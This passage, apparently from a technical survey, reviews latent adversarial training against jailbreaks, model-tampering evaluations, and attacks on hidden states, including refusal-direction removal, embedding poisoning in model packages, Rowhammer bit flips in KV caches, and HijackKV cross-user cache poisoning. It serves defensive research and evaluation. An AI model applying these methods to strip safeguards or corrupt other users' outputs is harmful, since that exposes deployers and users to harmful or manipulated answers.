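With s = 1, a radius of 1 halves the answer, and a radius of 3 reduces it to a tenth. The effect of an attack shrinks by the same factor, because the model responds less to everything in the prompt. As the radius grows without limit, the answer approaches zero, which makes the model immune to attack but also useless. The bound allows this kind of error because its constant does not shrink with ε. The theory therefore predicts that the model becomes less useful as it becomes more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues saw both effects when they increased the radius for Gemma.

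The bound is also worse when the singular values are very unequal. With two dimensions and ε = 1, singular values of 1 and 1 give a fraction of 2/2 = 1, while 2 and 0.5 give 16.06/1.06, or about 15. Fu and Wang therefore modified CAT to penalise variance in the singular values, and called the result ER-CAT. They tested both methods on 100 harmful requests, with four attacks that append tokens and two that rewrite the prompt. The table averages the success rates over the six attacks. Usefulness is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older reference model.

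| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
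| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Embedding training made all six models harder to break, but it also lowered the usefulness of each by at least 14 points, and Mistral's by 75. Adding the penalty (ER-CAT) gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness on the Vicuna and Mistral models, and more robustness on Llama-2 and Qwen. It made Llama-3.1 and Gemma slightly less robust on average and also less useful.

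These results are weak evidence for the theory. ER-CAT weighted the safety part of the loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and this difference alone could explain its better usefulness on Vicuna and Mistral. Varying the penalty strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser. They also kept ε at 0.05 in the main experiments, so those experiments do not test the central prediction about the radius.

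A linear model leaves out much of what matters in a jailbreak. It predicts a number, so it has no counterpart to the choice between refusing and complying. Its attacker makes small continuous changes to examples, whereas a real attacker picks tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error of a model trained on a simplified loss. It covers only perturbations at the embedding, so it does not explain why LAT at deeper layers should help.

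### Cheaper versions and new comparisons

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the attacker's search takes about two thirds of the computation in LAT when it uses eight PGD steps. They ran the search on a copy of the model without the least important quarter of its MLP neurons, then applied the perturbation to the full model. They also trained only a small correction to the hidden states of the last tokens instead of all the weights. This reduced the computation per step by 29.6% on average.

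Their test used language models as classifiers, and GCG appended tokens to make them misjudge film reviews. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Model | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | Cheaper LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

LAT outperformed CAT on all three models, which suggests that deeper perturbations help. The comparison is not quite fair, though, since LAT changed all the weights and CAT less than 1% of them. The version that needed less compute was considerably less robust. Its robustness also depended on where the correction was applied. On Pythia, extending the correction from the last token to the last 20 lowered GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%, while placing it late in the network made it much less effective. Removing half the neurons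 from the copy instead of a quarter raised the success rate to 89%, because the perturbations no longer carried over to the full model. He and colleagues left open-ended text generation for later work.

Other researchers have used targeted LAT as a baseline and found a larger loss of usefulness than Sheshadri and colleagues did. Merzouk and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B harmless prompts that sound toxic. The original model refused 53% of them, and the LAT model refused 99%. LAT had barely affected how Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 model handled milder harmless requests, so the measured loss depends heavily on how close the test prompts are to the line between harmless and harmful.

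Merzouk and colleagues keep the latent attack but replace the harmful requests with 66 statements from personality questionnaires. The model learns to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while the attacker pushes it to agree. On Qwen3-8B, this brought the success rates of direct requests and five jailbreak methods close to zero, and the model refused 66% of the toxic-sounding prompts. The data contained no harmful requests, so the model cannot have memorised them. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that personality and harm avoidance share hidden features. The model began to lose general ability after 30 training steps, and they stopped there.

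*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared LAT with a defence that adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. LAT reached higher peak safety on three of four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but the LAT model was markedly less useful. An operator can adjust the vector's strength at any time, whereas changing a LAT model's balance between safety and usefulness requires retraining.

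### Tests on the hidden layers themselves

Gu and colleagues trained models to withstand changes to their activations. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds a rescaled random vector at a layer where the Activation Steering Attack had succeeded and trains the model to still give its original safe reply. After only 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the original ones, in a proportion chosen to keep accuracy on a common-sense test within five points of its original value.

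After training, the attack's success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell on all six models in the trial. It fell from 60% to 28% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 36% to 13% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also fell at neighbouring layers, so the training did not simply move the weakness one layer along. But the training and the test used the same kind of random perturbation. The gradient version of the attack, in which the attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation, would be a harder test.

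In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested a perturbation along a chosen direction. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two further-trained versions, one using embedding training and one using Casper and colleagues' LAT at the fourth layer. For each model, they computed a refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then removed this direction from the residual stream at every layer and token, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

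When each model had its own direction removed, the original model refused 20.4% of the requests, the embedding-trained model 38.1% and the LAT model 16.9%. The confidence intervals for the original and LAT models overlap, although Abbas and colleagues describe LAT as notably worse. It is clearer that embedding training helped in this test and LAT did not. The direction computed from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three models. When the attacker used directions from other models, the LAT model held up somewhat better.

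Latent adversarial training (LAT) made refusal more concentrated, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more directions. After training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. That makes it easier for an attacker to find and remove most of what drives refusal. The study covers only one model and one way of changing the activations.

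The trials fall into two groups according to what their tests changed.

| Trial | Perturbed in training | Changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | One hidden layer | Inputs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Several hidden layers, sometimes also embeddings | Prompts, and weights in the relearning test |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Embeddings | Prompts, and embeddings for versions of one model |
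| Fu and Wang | Embeddings | Prompts |
| He and colleagues | Embeddings or hidden layers | Appended tokens |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Embeddings and four hidden layers | Prompts |
| Assogba and colleagues | Hidden layers, in the LAT baseline | Prompts |
| Gu and colleagues | Vulnerable hidden layers | Hidden layers |
| Abbas and colleagues | Embeddings or one hidden layer | Hidden layers |

There is good evidence that training against hidden perturbations helps language models resist new adversarial prompts, though it usually makes them somewhat less useful. The evidence that it also protects their hidden layers is limited and mixed. For example, Mishra and colleagues could still steer a LAT-trained Llama-3-8B through its hidden layers, even though it had resisted their text attack.

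## Comparisons of hidden-layer tests with input attacks across many models

Models that are easier to break through their hidden layers might also be easier to break with prompts, even though a single model can resist one kind of attack better than the other. Whether this pattern holds matters most for models that the public can use only through an interface. Outsiders can't write to the hidden states of such a model, so its developer's hidden-layer tests help assess the risk from outsiders only if the results predict what prompts can do.

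### The case for tests harsher than real use

A search for harmful prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that no evaluator can search all prompts, since there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. They borrow the safety-engineering principle that a critical system should withstand stresses at least as severe as those it will meet in use. Buildings, for example, are designed to carry several times the expected load. They propose testing language models with "model tampering attacks", which change the activations or the weights, even when the model's users can change neither.

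The comparison with buildings is imperfect. A building that holds five times the expected load will also hold the expected load, but a model that withstands every hidden perturbation within a budget may still fail on a prompt whose hidden state lies outside that budget. Conversely, a model may fail the hidden-layer test only at states that no prompt produces. A hidden-layer result therefore doesn't guarantee the same result under input attacks, so researchers have to attack many models in both ways to see whether the results agree.

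### Sixty-five versions of one model

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could be misused. They saved eight checkpoints per method during training and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of this knowledge.

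Five attacks changed only the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a further token search called BEAST, and a handwritten introduction that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. Six were tampering attacks:

- Two perturbed hidden states within an ℓ2 limit, one at the embeddings and the other at layer 5. Both changed only the positions of a fixed sentence that introduced the questions.
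- Two made small changes to the weights without using any biology. One removed the least important 15% of the weights (pruning), and the other fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text (benign fine-tuning).
- Two fine-tuned the model on biology papers. One adjusted all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

Each attack had to use the same added text or perturbation for every question, so that it could not simply supply the answers.

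For each method, the table shows the accuracy of the checkpoint that best combined forgetting with general ability. The original model scored 70%, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
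| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Input attacks recovered at most 14 percentage points of accuracy, while tampering recovered at least 31 for every method except TAR, whose model often did not write fluently. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge. The most effective attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers. In one version, a single gradient step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is too little training to teach the subject again, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

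### Which attacks succeed on the same models

Each of the 65 models has 11 results, one per attack. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of these results that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation, which they took as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

That figure is less striking than it looks. If all checkpoints from the same method had been identical, the eight methods would have given only eight distinct points, which span at most seven dimensions, so seven combinations would have explained everything. The analysis also centred the results without putting the attacks on a common scale, so the attacks with the largest effects counted most. The first combination mainly separated the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology from the other nine.

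The five input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks correlated more weakly, both with one another and with the input attacks. However, the embedding attack, the layer-5 attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning all correlated with the best input attack on each model. Versions of Llama that revealed more under a hidden perturbation therefore also tended to reveal more under the best input attack.

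Part of this agreement could arise because a checkpoint that has forgotten little has little for any attack to recover, which lowers all the results together. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by giving more weight to checkpoints with better unlearning. They also warn that the 65 points are not independent, so the very low p-values are not a formal test.

### A private attack from the UK AI Security Institute

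Some of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and had an input attack that the rest of the team could not see. This is closer to an evaluator's real situation, because evaluators don't know what the next attack will be. Correlations with this attack were weaker than with the public input attacks, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning still had a clear one. The two attacks on hidden states had tracked the public attacks but did not reliably predict the results of this one.

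Che and colleagues also checked whether the tampering results predicted models' scores on different questions, using the institute's own test of biological capabilities. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP-Bio scores. After removing the part of the test scores that WMDP-Bio accuracy predicted, the researchers found only weak correlations between the remainder and the tampering results, again except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks but not necessarily about new tasks.

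The two least targeted attacks were the best guides, possibly because they disturb the model without aiming at the suppressed knowledge. Their success would then depend mostly on how fragile the suppression is. An optimised perturbation may instead exploit a weakness that other attacks cannot.

### Predicting the worst case, and staying above it

Evaluators want to estimate the most damage any prompt could do. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions to predict each model's worst result under input attacks from its results under a few other attacks. They tested each regression on models from an unlearning method left out of the fitting. With three predictors, the best score was 0.77 when all three were input attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks were also allowed (0.82 in one version of the paper). They call this score r, a correlation, in the main text but plot it as R², the share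 of variation explained, in the appendix.

The gain is modest under either reading, and the method made finding one more likely. The search that allowed tampering attacks also included every trio of input attacks only, so its best score could not be lower than that of the input-only search. It covered 165 possible trios, drawn from five input attacks and six tampering attacks, compared with 10 for the input attacks alone. Each of the five trios with the smallest prediction errors contained a tampering attack, but so do about nine in ten of all possible trios. The embedding attack appeared in two of the five, including the best, and the layer-5 attack appeared in none.

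Tampering results did not consistently help predict the average success of input attacks. Che and colleagues argue that their regressions understate the value of tampering, because the input attacks resemble one another more than a truly new attack would resemble them. GCG and AutoPrompt, for example, correlated at 0.88. But the hidden-state attacks were worse at predicting the success of the private input attack than that of the public ones, so there is little reason to expect them to predict unfamiliar attacks better.

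The study's most useful result for a cautious evaluator is that fine-tuning gave a conservative estimate of what prompts could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. It recovered at least as much as the private attack on 60 models. In the abstract, Che and colleagues attribute this result to "model tampering attacks" in general, which include changes to activations, but their evidence comes only from changes to the weights. For attacks on hidden states, they report a correlation but not an upper limit.

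### Nine models trained on refusals

All 65 models came from one base model and one kind of training. Che and colleagues also ran their 11 attacks on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured compliance with harmful requests. One of the nine had undergone LAT, and another complied with almost anything. Across these nine, they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and the success of input attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

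Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on eight of the nine models. The exception was the model that complied with almost anything, so there was little to gain by attacking it. Fine-tuning generally did not surpass Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs, though the tampering results did correlate with Cascade's. The conservative estimate therefore held against five public attacks but failed against Cascade, a stronger attack of the kind evaluators most need it to cover.

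### Thirty-three models, and simply asking

A broader comparison gives better evidence that embedding attacks predict the results of input attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested 33 open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Phi and Gemma. They combined six input attacks, trying 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests and counting the attack as successful if any prompt worked. This took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 processor. They then checked how well three much faster tests predicted the results. An embedding attack took about five seconds, while prefilling the opening words of a compliant reply and making the harmful request without any attack took about a second each.

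The embedding attack predicted the results well, which supports the link that Xhonneux and colleagues had drawn from four versions of one model. But plain requests ranked the models even better. Across model families, the ranking under plain requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking under the combined attack, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests.

Most models complied with fewer than 5% of plain requests, even models that the combined attack often broke, so plain requests show which of two models is weaker but give a poor estimate of how weak it is. The test also needs many requests. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, a test with 50 of them will find no failure about 60% of the time, compared with 5% for a test with 300. Beyer and colleagues found that the embedding attack ranked models better than plain requests did when the test used fewer than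 50 requests, and gave a closer linear fit at any number.

A test with no attack predicted the ranking as well as the embedding attack did, or better. The embedding attack's success as a predictor is therefore weak evidence that access to hidden states reveals something other tests miss, and all of these tests may largely measure how firmly a model refuses.

Hidden states can also help predict the success of input attacks, even when no one perturbs those states. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, in 380 ordered pairs. The more similar two models' hidden representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had low transfer, although some dissimilar pairs shared strong jailbreaks too. Measuring this similarity requires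 access to both models' activations.

### When every model fails

A test can rank models only if some do better than others. Easley and Farquhar found that embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence unless they limited how many dimensions the attacker controlled. Limiting the size of the change instead was not practical, because the embeddings in successful attacks already had almost the same length and direction as the originals, which left little room to separate strong attacks from weak ones. An unrestricted attack can show that changing a model's internal representations breaks it, but not which models will resist prompts.

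Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, found a similar pattern for changes to the weights. They ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters and scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. For each of the eight attacks that fine-tuned the model, they tried 40 settings per model and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack, which trains the model on harmful examples containing a fixed jailbreak phrase, averaged 0.84.

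The ninth attack, the only one on hidden states, optimised 20 embedding vectors. It was comparatively weak on models with seven or eight billion parameters, possibly because of how the researchers ran it. One run took seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so they used a single published configuration instead of searching through 40. Their scoring was also stricter than that of Schwinn and colleagues, whose attack with similar vectors succeeded on almost every request. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that hidden states are harder to exploit than weights.

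TamperBench includes no input attacks, so it can't test whether vulnerability to tampering predicts vulnerability to input attacks. Its results do show that differences in ability can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. Under malicious fine-tuning and similar attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base looked more resistant than Qwen3-8B-Base, averaging 0.76 against 0.84, because it gave worse answers, though the two models refused about equally rarely. Scores for two attacks could correlate across such models because both depend on ability, even if the attacks exploit unrelated weaknesses.

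*Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers on both tampering studies, draws a stronger conclusion from the stress-test argument. Casper says that fine-tuning has so far brought out harmful abilities at least as well as any other method, so if a model withstands it, the developer could base a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release) on that result, even if the model's weights are private. Cascade's results show that the claim about fine-tuning may not hold for every attack. The safety case also depends on having a model that withstands fine-tuning, and Casper said that the most resistant models at the time could withstand dozens of fine-tuning examples. TamperBench includes five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of them trained with LAT. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst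 score, by 0.12, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

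## Demonstrations on systems that store or send hidden states

The previous section described developers' tests on hidden layers that outsiders could not reach. Other systems expose their hidden states by sending them over a network, keeping them in memory that several customers share, or computing them from text that strangers supply. Depending on the system, an attacker may need full control of the model or only an ordinary user account.

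### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware can change every hidden layer and delete any of the model's built-in checks, though this adds little to what they can already do by fine-tuning.

An attacker can also alter a model package before a user downloads it. In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added code to a package that the model's user would run. The code recognises certain harmful requests and shifts the embeddings of the words that carry the harmful meaning. The weights and the text of the request stay the same, so scanning either does not reveal the attack. The average success rate was 96.43% across six open chat models and 150 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-chat still refused after small shifts and wrote about something else after large ones, but many intermediate shifts produced harmful answers.

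The victim is an organisation that deploys the package and relies on the model to refuse harmful requests. The attack works only if the organisation runs the attacker's code, which could do worse things than change embeddings. Yuan and colleagues call for integrity checks on the embeddings. A digital signature over the whole package would reveal changes made after publication, including changes to the code that comparing the weights alone would miss. It would not help against a publisher who added the attack code before signing.

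### Features sent over a link

In split computing, a mobile device sends the hidden representation h(x) to a server. An attacker who can replace the transmission can attack the hidden layer directly, without access to either machine. The success rate depends heavily on the hidden budget, as the experiments on image classifiers showed.

The server could look for unusual features. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks*, an early version of their split-computing paper, Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia (2023) tested this with Local Outlier Factor, which flags vectors that lie in much sparser regions than their neighbours do. They repeated the test 100 times, each time with five ImageNet classes.

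| Features received | Classifier accuracy | Flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.0% | 8.7% |
| Large random noise added | 20.8% | 100% |
| PGD with a budget of 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The detector caught all of the random noise but flagged the PGD features less often than clean ones, even though PGD is not designed to avoid detection.

Authentication is more reliable. The device computes a code from the features and a secret key, and the server rejects any message whose code doesn't match. This protects features in transit, but an attacker who controls the device can still produce a valid code for any features.

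### Vehicles that share feature maps

In collaborative perception, each vehicle turns its lidar (laser) scan into a feature map and broadcasts it. Other vehicles combine the maps they receive with their own to detect objects outside their view. An attacker only has to take part in this exchange to send them a manipulated feature map.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied this attack in simulated traffic built from recorded drives. Vehicle i sends the map mᵢ = F(xᵢ), and the victim computes its detections from all N maps:

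Z = G(m₁, …, mᵢ + δ, …, m_N), with no number in δ larger than 0.1

The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed objects and false alarms. One vehicle in each group is malicious. The last column gives scores for a version of the detector that combines maps by median instead of mean.

| Vehicles | No attack | Attack | Attack, medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
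| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 86.3 |

Random noise within the same limit had no effect. Honest vehicles dilute the malicious map, but three attackers who coordinated their changes reduced the score of a group of six to 35.1. Taking the median also discards some useful information, which lowered the score for six vehicles from 92.9 to 90.8 when there was no attack.

Adversarial training on altered maps worked better. For a group of four with one attacker, it raised the score from 52.3 to 90.0 without reducing accuracy on clean maps. A model trained against one attacker fell to 75.3 against three attackers, while a model trained against three scored 88.5. These results may be too optimistic, because the attacker could take only one gradient step per frame, starting from the previous frame's perturbation.

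An attacker without the victim's weights did much worse. Perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of the network lowered the two-vehicle score only from 82.2 to 81.3. Two networks with the same function can represent features differently, for example by storing them in a different order, whereas pixels mean the same thing to every network. Tu and colleagues therefore let the attacker eavesdrop on the victim's messages and train the copy to produce similar ones, which lowered the score to 72.5. This obstacle had become smaller by 2026, when *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* reported stealthy attacks that transfer between different perception models without any queries and run in real time.

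*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks with fabricated data succeeded in over 86% of simulated cases. The researchers also carried out the attacks in real-world experiments. Honest vehicles detected 91.5% of the simulated attacks by jointly looking for contradictions, with false alarms in 3% of cases.

That detector needs a contradiction of about 2.7 square metres to raise an alarm, so it misses an attacker who slightly shifts a real car's perceived position instead of inventing a car. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, shifted the perceived position of a nearby car by up to half a metre per frame. Over several frames, the car appeared to drift into the victim's lane. In a driving simulator, this caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios.

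Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. The attack changes about 50 of a feature map's roughly 140,000 locations, so it barely affects a detector that measures the distance between whole maps. A new detector that examines the features around each safety-critical object caught 58–84% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Authentication doesn't stop these attacks, because the attacker is a legitimate participant with a valid identity. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) assumes that the victim's own feature map may also be compromised, so a vehicle can't use its own view as a trusted reference.

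### The KV cache

A language model generates text one token at a time, and every new token depends on all earlier ones. To avoid recomputing them, the model keeps a KV cache. At each layer, it turns a token's hidden state into a key, k, and a value, v, and stores both. The newest token produces a query, q, which the attention layer compares with all stored keys:

weight of token j = softmax over j of (q · kⱼ / √d)

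output = sum over j of (weight of token j) · vⱼ

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If an attacker changes the second key so that its score becomes 4, the two weights swap. If the attacker changes a value instead, the weights at that layer stay the same, but the layer combines different content. Since keys and values are computed from hidden states, writing to the cache is a direct hidden-layer attack on tokens the model has already processed.

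Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, assumed an attacker who can write to the cache, for instance through a compromised server. They added noise to stored keys, erased them or rotated them at selected layers. Strong corruption reduced the F1 score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, from 77.4 to 7.2, while accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell by more than 23%. The effect depended on the model and the type of corruption. In one test, erasing keys did not lower Llama-2-7B's accuracy at predicting the next token.

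In the study's bound, moving a key by at most ε changes the score q · k by at most ‖q‖ε. Hossain and colleagues extend this bound to the model's final scores, but there the constant must also account for the values and all later layers. Their tests of three defences are uninformative because GPT-2 and Llama-2, when attacked, scored 60% on a paraphrase test with each defence and with none.

### Replacing part of a conversation's cache

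Corrupted keys mostly damage the output. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) replaced part of the cache with a segment that the same model had computed for another topic, in order to redirect the output. The attacker must be able to read and write caches, either where a service stores them or while it moves them between pieces of hardware.

While four Qwen3 models were explaining how to make espresso, the researchers overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the cache with entries from an explanation of the life of stars. They also varied when the swap happened, the maximum answer length and which layers were affected, giving 324 configurations. The topic changed in 64 of them, all of which had every layer swapped. Judging by the list of settings, 108 configurations replaced every layer, so the topic changed in about 59% of those.

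The other configurations replaced only a quarter of the layers, either the earliest or the latest. The study therefore doesn't show that an attacker must replace every layer, since replacing half or three quarters might also work. Partial replacement still had some effect, and in one case replacing the last quarter made the model repeat items 6 to 8 of a numbered list. The topic may have survived because the unchanged layers still held the original conversation.

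A larger swap did not always have a stronger effect. In one series with Qwen3-8B, replacing 25% of the cache changed the topic only after about 800 more tokens, and replacing 50% made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Replacing 75% switched the topic at once, though the answer still ended with a table about coffee. All the tests used the same two topics, so the success rate may not hold for other topics.

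### One flipped bit in the cache

An attacker may be able to change the cache without write permission. One possible method is Rowhammer, a hardware attack that repeatedly activates rows of a memory chip until a bit in a neighbouring row flips, even if that row belongs to another customer's program.

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models to answer multiple-choice questions or classify questions by type, then flipped one bit in a stored value at the last token of the prompt. Each position they chose pushed the model towards one particular answer, whatever the question. The success rate was almost always 100% and never below 97%.

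How much a bit flip changes a number depends on the bit's position. In the 16-bit format used here, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Training or certifying a model against small changes to its activations does not protect it against a change that large.

The attacker does not need the victim's weights, because bit positions found on the public model also worked on its fine-tuned versions. Every victim was a fine-tuned copy of the model on which the attacker searched, and Al Nahian and colleagues did not test models trained separately with the same architecture, so their description of the attacker as knowing only the architecture overstates the result. For one answer on Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker could choose among 17 single bits that each worked at least 98% of the time.

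The researchers also report carrying out the complete attack physically on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. A bit flip took 23–32 milliseconds, while the model needed about 226 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt. However, the repeatable physical flip documented in the paper is at a different bit from the one reportedly used in the complete attack, so the report of a physical attack is hard to assess.

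Defences that inspect prompts or weights miss the attack because it changes neither. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, it reduces memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%, so some operators leave it off. ECC can also miss three flips in the same block of data.

### A corrupted block that many requests read

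A bit flip in one request's cache disappears when the request ends. But many services start every request with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), compute its cache once, and let all requests read that copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured the effects of flipping one bit in the shared copy. They injected the flips in software into vLLM, a widely used serving program, running Qwen3-8B.

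They avoided flipping the highest exponent bit, because doing so can turn the output into nonsense and reveal the fault. The table shows flips that changed a stored value by a quarter to a half. It counts only questions the model had answered correctly before the flip.

| Task | Answers changed | Answers made wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
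| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Most of the changed programs were still correct, but most of the changed trivia answers were wrong. The figures include some ordinary variation, since processing the questions in different batches without any flip changed 11% of the programs and made 1.5% of the reasoning answers wrong. The trivia figure is also somewhat too high, because the scoring rejected answers such as "Tamar River" when the expected answer was "Tamar". Yamamoto and Matsuura themselves judged 47% of the changes to trivia answers harmful.

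The damage fell mainly on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway. In the trivia test, these made up 11% of the questions and accounted for all the damage. The wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes, so an operator who monitors outputs is unlikely to notice the fault.

Yamamoto and Matsuura instead compute a checksum of each block when the service stores it and verify it before each use. This detected all 120 injected flips with no false alarms and almost no loss of speed. A flip between the check and the use still goes undetected, but it affects only one batch. At the error rate for reasoning questions, a corrupted block would spoil about 380 of 10,000 answers without the check, and about one with the check and batches of 32.

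No one has demonstrated the full physical attack. Researchers have shown that an outsider can detect whether a service has cached a given prompt, and that Rowhammer can flip a chosen bit of this kind, but not how to place such a flip in a long-lived shared block. The attacker also needs to share a graphics card with the victim, without hardware partitioning and with ECC off. With ECC on, an A6000 had 94 detectable errors for every silent one. Researchers have not produced such flips on cards with high-bandwidth memory, or on two data-centre cards, the A10 and L4.

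Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a fix. The maintainers declined the fix because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Their view is reasonable for the hardware attack, which depends on many conditions, but the next attack requires none of those conditions.

### Reaching the cache with ordinary text

A service that shares caches needs a rule for when a stored entry fits a new request. The usual rule, prefix reuse, requires all the text up to and including the cached passage to match. This is safe but often prevents reuse, because the same document may follow a different introduction in each request. Position-independent reuse matches passages separately, so the service can reuse the cached version of a company handbook wherever the handbook appears.

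A passage's keys and values depend on everything before it. In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited this with ordinary queries. The attacker submits a common passage after specially chosen text, and the service caches the passage's keys and values. When another user submits the same passage, the service reuses the cached keys and values, which still carry the influence of the attacker's text even though that text isn't in the second user's prompt.

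HijackKV had an average success rate of 94% in a single attempt. It still worked when only 10% of the passages matched, and after more than 1,000 tokens of unrelated text. Services often recompute 10–20% of reused entries to improve accuracy, but even recomputing 50% did not stop the attack. The attacker chooses the text using a local copy of the model, and text chosen on one model also worked on others.

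HijackKV writes only states that the model computed from text, unlike attacks that flip bits or add steering vectors. The stored states are reachable, but not from the victim's prompt. Checking whether a state looks natural therefore doesn't stop the attack, and neither does a checksum, because the entries were already harmful when the service stored them. Prefix reuse prevents the attack, since the victim's request would have to contain the attacker's text. Keeping a separate cache for each user or trusted group also works, but produces fewer cache matches. vLLM supports separate caches through a setting called a cache salt.

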